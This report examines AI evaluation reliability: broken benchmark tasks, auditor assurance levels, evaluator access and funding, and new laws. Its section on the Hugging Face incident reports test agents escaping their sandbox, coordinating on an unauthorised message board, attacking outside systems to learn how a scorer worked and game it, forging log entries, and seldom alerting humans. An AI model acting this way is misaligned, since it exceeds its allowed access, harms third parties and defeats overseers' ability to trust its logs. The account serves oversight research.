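The 59.4% figure is easy to misread without the record of the audit. OpenAI reviewed only problems that were difficult for o3, so 59.4% is the share of faulty problems among those, not in the whole set. For the whole set, the audit supports a minimum of 16%.

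OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also moved its public dashboard to the new test and expected a "clearer signal" from it, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro as well and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Software flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers examined separately. The agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found that 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) were broken, while the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after the audit.

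By then the best score was 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it passed at least 105. Some of the broken tasks had such weak tests that an incomplete fix could pass. In other cases the model may have guessed the missing requirement or remembered the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

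The share of broken tasks is uncertain because reviewers disagree about what a good programmer could infer from a vague description. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that one person who checked the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, and got no reply after reporting the problem to the maintainers. Any of these shares could affect whether a model meets a threshold.

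Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark originally contained 350 very difficult problems by professional mathematicians. On May 11, 2026, the company's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42% of the problems and presented a corrected set of 338. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

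According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarises Epoch's findings, scores rose after the correction but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the new version as showing a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability. However, for the older models that Epoch retested, only the questions had changed.

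The faulty questions did not change the ranking because every model had faced the same ones. They would have been a much bigger problem for a fixed threshold. In Tier 4, the hardest part, 19 of the original 50 problems were faulty. If each fault had caused the test to reject a correct answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%, and a rule that took effect at 70% would never have applied to any model. Comparing Astra's 98% on Tier 4, which OpenAI announced in September, with a score from 2025 would therefore be misleading unless the record named the version of the test.

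A checker could re-score the stored outputs for questions where Epoch changed only the answer key. But if the question itself changed, someone has to run the old model again, which may no longer be possible if its developer has withdrawn it.

### The run logs: what the Hugging Face investigation could check

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cyber attacks, escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. One early account was OpenAI's report, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, that the agents had wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark.

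OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the logs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published their findings on August 26. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for the research group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received:

- about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and unedited reasoning of one agent;
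- a copy of an unauthorised message board on which the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files;
- answers from nine OpenAI researchers;
- free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material, at a cost of about $400,000.

On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third visit, OpenAI added nearly 1,200 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. The investigators revised their report substantially after each return visit, so the selection of logs affected what they reported.

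To check whether the logs were complete, they also drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, however, so they probably had a little over 90% of what the agents did there. An outsider with only the transcripts could not have made this estimate, because it required a second record of the same events.

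The logs changed the explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Many agents concluded that their tasks were impossible and looked for ways to cheat. Within hours of setting up the board, they could generate the correct answer to any task, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues therefore concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

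As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the test did not include the supposed transcript check. The agents could apparently have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

The strongest evidence against simple theft is that the agents already had the answers. The investigators also had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 joined at least partly to get information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 to get solutions or other agents' attempts. The first motive was the main one for about 60 agents, and the second for about 30. These figures are less reliable because nobody had time to check the classification carefully, and because an agent may have wanted another agent's attempt to learn about the scorer.

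The transcripts also showed conduct that no score would have shown. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Only three to six considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone.

### Where the two accounts agree and differ

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It was 37 pages long, compared with 91 for the investigators' report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two reports agree on the main dates and the models involved. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it did not intend to release. The investigators attribute about 95% of the activity to that model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

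This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because OpenAI's report drew partly on the investigation. The investigators also did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

OpenAI wrote that the agents expected Hugging Face to hold models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks, and that they acted to solve those tasks. The outside report puts more weight on deceiving the scorer as a motive. The accounts differ mostly in emphasis, since OpenAI also discusses cheating as a common problem in training and testing. But the evidence for the outside version is easier to examine, because that report quotes the agents' reasoning. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI's report for including almost none of that reasoning.

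OpenAI's report covers a longer period. According to the report, agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, but advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on July 5 and resumed cyber evaluations two days later. It noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. The company concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

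The public knows most of this only from OpenAI. The company limited the outside investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. It also limited the investigation to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, which did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

### When the model can alter the log

Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which agents had made the log show a false command or result. Reviewers normally assume that the tested model had no influence on the log. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious trials, such as a command that returned the word "SPOOFTEST", but they could not rule out having missed better forgeries.

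A checksum like the one Northfield published would not help, because these agents altered their logs during the run. The October incident practices address this danger by advising against giving agents access to the logs.

The message board had a similar weakness, because agents had gained control of the system that stored it before OpenAI copied it on July 20, and could probably have deleted or changed messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had done so, since they saw no successful deletion in the transcripts and the agents had little reason to try. But they had no transcripts from the week before the copy, when the agents were most able to do it.

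The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days because many ran to millions of tokens, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken a small part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the *Brief independent investigation* objected that using a model to analyse the transcripts would fail completely if the models were working together to deceive people.

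This matters most for the reassuring finding that agents rarely tried to hide from humans, as opposed to automatic checks. That finding comes from searches by the same model. Running a second search with another company's model and having people read a larger sample would be a fairly easy way to test it.

The investigators could not re-run the events, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. They could read what the agents had done, but could not change the instructions, remove the impossible tasks or take away the message board to find out which of these had led to the attack. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

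## Who does the checking, with what access and whose money

The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack could examine only the weeks and questions that OpenAI agreed to, and they depended on OpenAI for every log. Most outside evaluators are in a similar position. The evidence on better arrangements comes mainly from evaluators' own accounts, expert workshops and the history of other industries. It is weaker than the test results in the earlier sections because hardly anyone has tried other arrangements with AI companies.

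### What an auditor can conclude

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, while at the highest, the auditor assumes that the company may be lying.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
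|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skilled elicitation to find; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; a partial view of the model's internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | The company's own tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
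| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

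The costs are loose estimates, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at the two upper levels. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

Suppose an auditor checks a claim by Northfield, an invented company, that Heron 2 stayed below the cyber threshold. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor would run its own cyber tasks and might well notice that the score rises with the budget, but it would have to rely on Northfield's account of which other tests the company had run. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of Northfield's tests, read the safety committee's minutes and interview its members, so it might learn that the team had stopped one test early. If Northfield were secretly training a stronger model, an auditor would probably need AAL-3 access to discover it, because the evidence would be in the company's records of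 computer use. AAL-4 is for cases where Northfield also falsifies those records.

Auditors at the lower levels are much more likely to catch carelessness than fraud. An AAL-2 auditor who repeats six of a company's 30 internal evaluations, chosen at random, has a 93% chance of catching at least one error if ten of the 30 are wrong, but only a 20% chance of catching a single falsified result.

Auditors at higher levels also examine more of the company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a correct finding about one part of a company that leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. They describe four ways this can happen:

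- The auditor examines the flagship product, while an internal model with fewer safeguards poses the greater risk.
- The company adds a tool or relaxes a filter after the audit, so customers no longer use the system that the auditor tested.
- Each component is safe alone, but agent software can combine many harmless-looking steps into a harmful one.
- The public interface is secure, but the computers that store the model's weights are not.

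Because of the second problem, they want every audit finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when any of them changes.

They propose AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI mainly because it is achievable. It matched the best outside assessments of the time, and there are probably enough evaluators to apply it widely. They concede that some other fields would not call an AAL-1 assessment an audit. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, for instance those that in the past year have released a system within three months of the state of the art. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and checks that customers are getting the model it tested. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets.

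The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, organisations that would get more work if developers accepted the proposal. But they also place their own field's best work at the lowest of the four levels, which does little to promote it.

Investigations do not always fit one level. The Hugging Face investigators read agents' unedited reasoning and questioned nine researchers, which is more than an AAL-1 auditor can expect. But they had only six days on site, and AAL-2 requires months.

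### Access to the model, information about it and time

Charnock and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating access to the model, information about it and time for testing as separate things. They combine the first two in the three levels that they match to the EU Code's "appropriate" access, and suggest when each level might be suitable:

| Access level | Matching words in the Code | When it might be suitable |
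|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box access, minimal information | "best practice" | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2: grey-box access, substantial information | "the state of the art" | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3: white-box access, comprehensive information | "more innovative" processes | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

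The right-hand column is more useful to a regulator than the middle one. The Code joins its three standards with "or", so if the match is right, a developer could claim that black-box access is appropriate for every model, however capable. To prevent this, the AI Office would have to say which level of access it expects for each kind of release.

Time can matter as much as access. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators' access before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days. Rate limits can use up much of that time. If a test needs 50,000 queries and the developer allows 500 an hour, the queries alone take more than four days. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators also run into faults that appear only after hours of testing, updates that invalidate earlier results, and providers that switch to a weaker version under heavy load without telling anyone.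 An evaluator with a week of access who has to start again on the fourth day has only about half the time left.

Developers have reasons to be careful about the access they give evaluators. Grey-box access can include the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, and a skilled evaluator can use these to work out details of the model's size and design. A version without refusal training would be valuable to a criminal who stole it from an evaluator. Evaluators who work for several companies may also accidentally carry knowledge from one to another.

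The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, held three workshops on these risks between October and December 2025. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on them and on consultations, 39 experts in all, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI companies. They list seven risks:

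- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its abilities from its outputs;
- tampering with the model;
- discovery of ways around its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of secrets;
- stolen passwords or keys;
- access that continues after the evaluation has ended.

The paper rates how severe each risk is for six kinds of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure. It proposes technical, procedural or contractual protections for each risk and assigns them to the developer, the evaluator or both. This is more practical than a general argument about openness, because a developer worried about leftover access can set accounts to expire instead of refusing access. The ratings are expert judgements, though, and are not based on a count of actual leaks. Google funded the project, which covered only models whose weights are not public and left out testing by government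 regulators.

Hurel and colleagues also summarise the Frontier Model Forum's account, in which outside assessment complements the developer's own work but does not replace it. The Forum's members are developers, and their internal tests unsurprisingly remain central. On this view, evaluators help when a company sees a need and invites them, but a regulator also needs evaluators who can work without the company's invitation.

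One of RUSI's recommendations is to agree on common terms, and the literature shows why. The same kind of access has different names in different publications:

| What the evaluator receives | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's written reasoning | Sometimes part of black-box | Grey-box | Not specified |
| Probabilities of possible outputs | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |
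| Further training of the model | White-box | "Outside-the-box" | Not specified |
| Training data | Counted as information, not model access | "Outside-the-box" | White-box |

Brundage and colleagues are themselves inconsistent, since they describe AAL-1 access as black-box but include the model's reasoning in it. A contract that promises "grey-box access" could therefore lead to an early dispute over what that includes. An evaluation record should list each item the evaluator received and for how many days.

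The three publications largely agree that evaluators need more access and that developers can provide it safely, but they are not independent of one another. Two of the five people who wrote the paper on access levels also contributed to the one on assurance levels, and RUSI thanks at least five other contributors to the assurance paper for their help. The field is small; Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI.

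### Evaluators who want to be invited back

Charities and AI companies provide most of the money for outside evaluation. Where a developer pays, it usually also chooses the evaluator, negotiates the contract and decides whether to offer another. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, described the effect in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, saying evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

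This is second-hand testimony, and Bauer-Kahan was promoting laws on the subject. But Brundage and colleagues, who work in the field, have written much the same under their own names, warning that assessors may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could make them lose access to future models. Neither account identifies a report that an evaluator softened. Such cases would be hard to find, since the contracts are mostly confidential.

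The evaluators in Bauer-Kahan's account were worried about access as well as contracts. Even an evaluator funded entirely by donations can't test an unreleased model unless the developer grants access. Changing who pays is therefore not enough, and evaluators also need a right of access that the developer can't withdraw after a bad report.

Other industries show the risks of letting companies choose, pay or employ their own checkers. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting, so it was partly checking work it had helped design. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent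 the regulator reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

People remember these cases because they went wrong, so they don't show how often paid checkers fail. Companies routinely hire security firms to break into their networks, and many want an honest answer because a real attacker would find the same holes. In the EU, makers of high-risk products need an accredited outside body to review the design, while authorities make spot checks and can order recalls. Client payment seems to do less damage when the client would suffer from a false result, or when someone else checks the checker. An AI developer would suffer from some mistakes, such as one that let its model be stolen, but it would suffer much less if its model helped a stranger make a biological weapon.

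A common safeguard is to limit how much an auditor earns from a single client, often to 10% or 15% of its fees. This is hard to apply with so few frontier developers. An evaluator that earned equal amounts from the six signatories of the White House Accord and had no other income would get 16.7% from each, which exceeds both limits. To stay under 10%, it would need at least eleven equal clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that evaluators could take on other work.

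They are stricter about personal interests. A lead auditor should hold no shares in the company, and people who move between developers and auditors should wait before working on an audit. Because so many experts come from the companies, recent employees could still help with narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio. They also suggested that each company give several groups the same access as its own safety staff. This would make it harder to punish one critic, since a company that excluded one group would still have to deal with the others.

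### Pooled money and neutral assignment

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which she wrote with Nicholas Garcia and the federation published, describes a version in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit.

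Who picks the auditor matters more than whether the fees are pooled. A developer that pays into a pool but still picks its auditor can reward a lenient one with more work, which it can't do if the clearinghouse picks. The main weakness is that paying the fees would be voluntary, so the developers most in need of an audit could stay out unless customers, insurers or the law made membership worthwhile.

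Insurers could also pay for audits directly, and they have a financial reason to want accurate answers. But they mostly care about losses they have agreed to cover. If a policy excludes catastrophic misuse, the insurer has little reason to pay for a biology trial. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, levies and funds run by regulators among the alternatives, but recommend none because there is so little evidence on how well they work. They did want to see progress by the end of 2026 in moving away from developers paying auditors directly.

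### What the new laws and promises change

California has started with the evaluators. In 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, which sets standards for the "independent verification organizations" that would employ them. AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. These laws should make evaluators easier to find, but registration does not prove that an evaluator can tell a weak cyber test from a strong one.

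Newsom left it to a group of experts to recommend, in a report due in November 2026, whether the most advanced developers should have evaluators embedded in the company and whether the state should define an adequate audit, Jefferson Public Radio reports. An embedded evaluator could see decisions as the company makes them, which would make it easier to notice tests that the company abandons or leaves out. But an evaluator who works next to the same colleagues for a year may find it harder to criticise them.

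SB 53 depends on such people too. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the law's "trust but verify" approach in their November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, but they write that California still has to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. For now, the state relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report.

They regard how much detail to require in companies' frameworks as one of the state's main choices. This choice directly affects verification, because an auditor can check "we test every model for at least 20 days before release" against dated logs but can't do the same with "we test our models thoroughly".

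Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. Annual audits suit things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions or protects its computers, but they suit models much less well. A developer that releases a new version every two months would release six between audits, and the auditor would examine most of them only after customers had used them for months. Brundage and colleagues propose combining yearly reviews of the organisation with extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and with automatic monitoring of the systems that change fastest.

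A legal duty can also change how people behave in an audit. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries instead that companies will test voluntarily for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both could be right. A law that requires only "an audit" gives companies a reason to choose the cheapest one, so it should at least specify the assurance level and the access. California's experts were considering part of what such a law should specify.

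The EU Code already expects developers of models with systemic risk to use independent external evaluators, including after release. Brundage and colleagues point out that this depends on whether the developer can find qualified ones. There are so few that a developer might honestly fail to find any, or might not look very hard. The AI Office could ask which evaluators the developer approached and what terms it offered. If they all declined because they would have had only three days, the developer would be responsible for not finding one.

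The White House Accord relies on promises. When the administration presented it in September 2026, the vice president praised the preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On December 3 they met officials and agreed on dates, which Reuters took from a White House statement:

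- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls, including ones that prevent models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for these controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

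The order of these steps is odd because an audit compares a company with a standard, but the auditor is due a month before the standards are. This could be an advantage if the auditor helps make the standards stricter, though it would then be checking compliance with rules it helped write. The company also hires the auditor, which makes the auditor a second party in the terms used here. None of the milestones covers the auditor's access, its fee or the publication of its findings, so a company could meet them all without telling the public what the auditor found.

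Six of the leading developers have accepted a date for hiring an outside auditor, which is more than most safety policies contained in 2025. Outsiders can easily check whether they have hired one. Each company could name its auditor in January and publish the contract with confidential parts removed.

### Federally funded centres as assessors

Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, the government does its own testing, and no developer's money is involved. Critics, including Hickok (2026) in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, object that the NSA both helps to set the threshold and decides which models exceed it. In an October 2026 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed a partial remedy, which is to give the testing to federally funded research and development centres, usually run by universities or non-profits.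 Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already do secret work on computer security.

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) reprints the memo with the details of the procedure:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks, as they do now.
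2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a centre.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps the full logs and the versions of the code.
4. It sends the department a classified report with its methods, results and the limits of the test. For each standard, the report states that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined.
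5. The Director of the NSA decides whether the model is covered.

The "undetermined" option is useful because a tester who can only answer yes or no may have to report an inconclusive result as a reassuring one.

Liu's precedent is FedRAMP, the programme through which federal agencies approve commercial cloud services. Outside assessors test a cloud company's security and write a report, and an agency official then decides whether to accept the risk. The government can therefore separate testing from the final decision and still keep control. Liu calls this separation "proven effective", but she gives no figures on how many faults the assessors found or missed.

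The comparison is weaker in two other respects. A cloud company can read FedRAMP's requirements before the assessor arrives, but the AI benchmarks are secret, so a developer can't easily dispute a mistaken result. Cloud companies also generally hire and pay their own FedRAMP assessors, an arrangement Liu wants to avoid, so FedRAMP is a precedent for the division of labour but not for the funding.

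Liu estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year, including new facilities, and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The money would initially pay for 15 to 30 evaluations a year, at $1 million to $5 million each in the first year and about $0.7 million to $3.3 million each later. Brundage and colleagues put an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, but that would cover company practices as well as the model.

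She calls her staffing figures "very general and hypothetical", and the Defense Department would have to make a proper estimate, but the figures are plausible. She allows 20 to 30 staff years for the testing itself, or very roughly one staff year per evaluation. That equals twelve people working for a month, which fits the order's 30-day limit. The limit would be harder to meet if four developers submitted models in the same month.

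The first-year cost is three to seven and a half times the annual budget of NIST's testing centre. Liu argues that this centre has too little money and staff to do the work within 30 days. But if Congress can provide $30 million for research centres, it could give that money to NIST instead, so NIST's current budget is not enough reason to choose the research centres. Her better argument is that the research centres already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and that the order was meant to keep the work among national security agencies.

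The most serious objection is that the centres depend on the government they would be advising. They are well protected against pressure from developers, because their contracts restrict outside work and an AI company can't take away their income. They have much less protection against the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and would sponsor the centres, assign the tests and receive the reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* presents the long partnership between such a centre and its agency as an advantage, because it ensures "alignment with government priorities". That alignment may be what a research programme needs, but it is a drawback in an evaluator that may have to tell the agency it is wrong.

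The Defense Department also buys AI, so if it badly wanted to use a model, a centre might feel pressure to finish quickly or to describe an unclear result as harmless. Under the definitions used here, an assessor working for a customer is closer to a second party than a third, even though no developer pays it.

Liu accepts that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement on the present arrangement. This seems right for errors in running the test. Specialists outside the NSA could notice a broken tool or weak elicitation, and they would write their report before the director decided. If the director then overruled them, there would be a written record of the disagreement.

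The centres could do much less about a bad threshold. If the agencies set it too high, a centre would apply it correctly and report that a dangerous model does not exceed it. Liu could fix this fairly easily by letting the centres comment on the benchmarks each year.

Somebody outside the Defense Department also has to read the reports, or a disagreement between a report and the director's decision could stay classified for decades. Hickok notes that the order gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. If the office's staff with security clearances received every report and the director's decision on it, they could count how often the two differed and publish the number without revealing any test questions.
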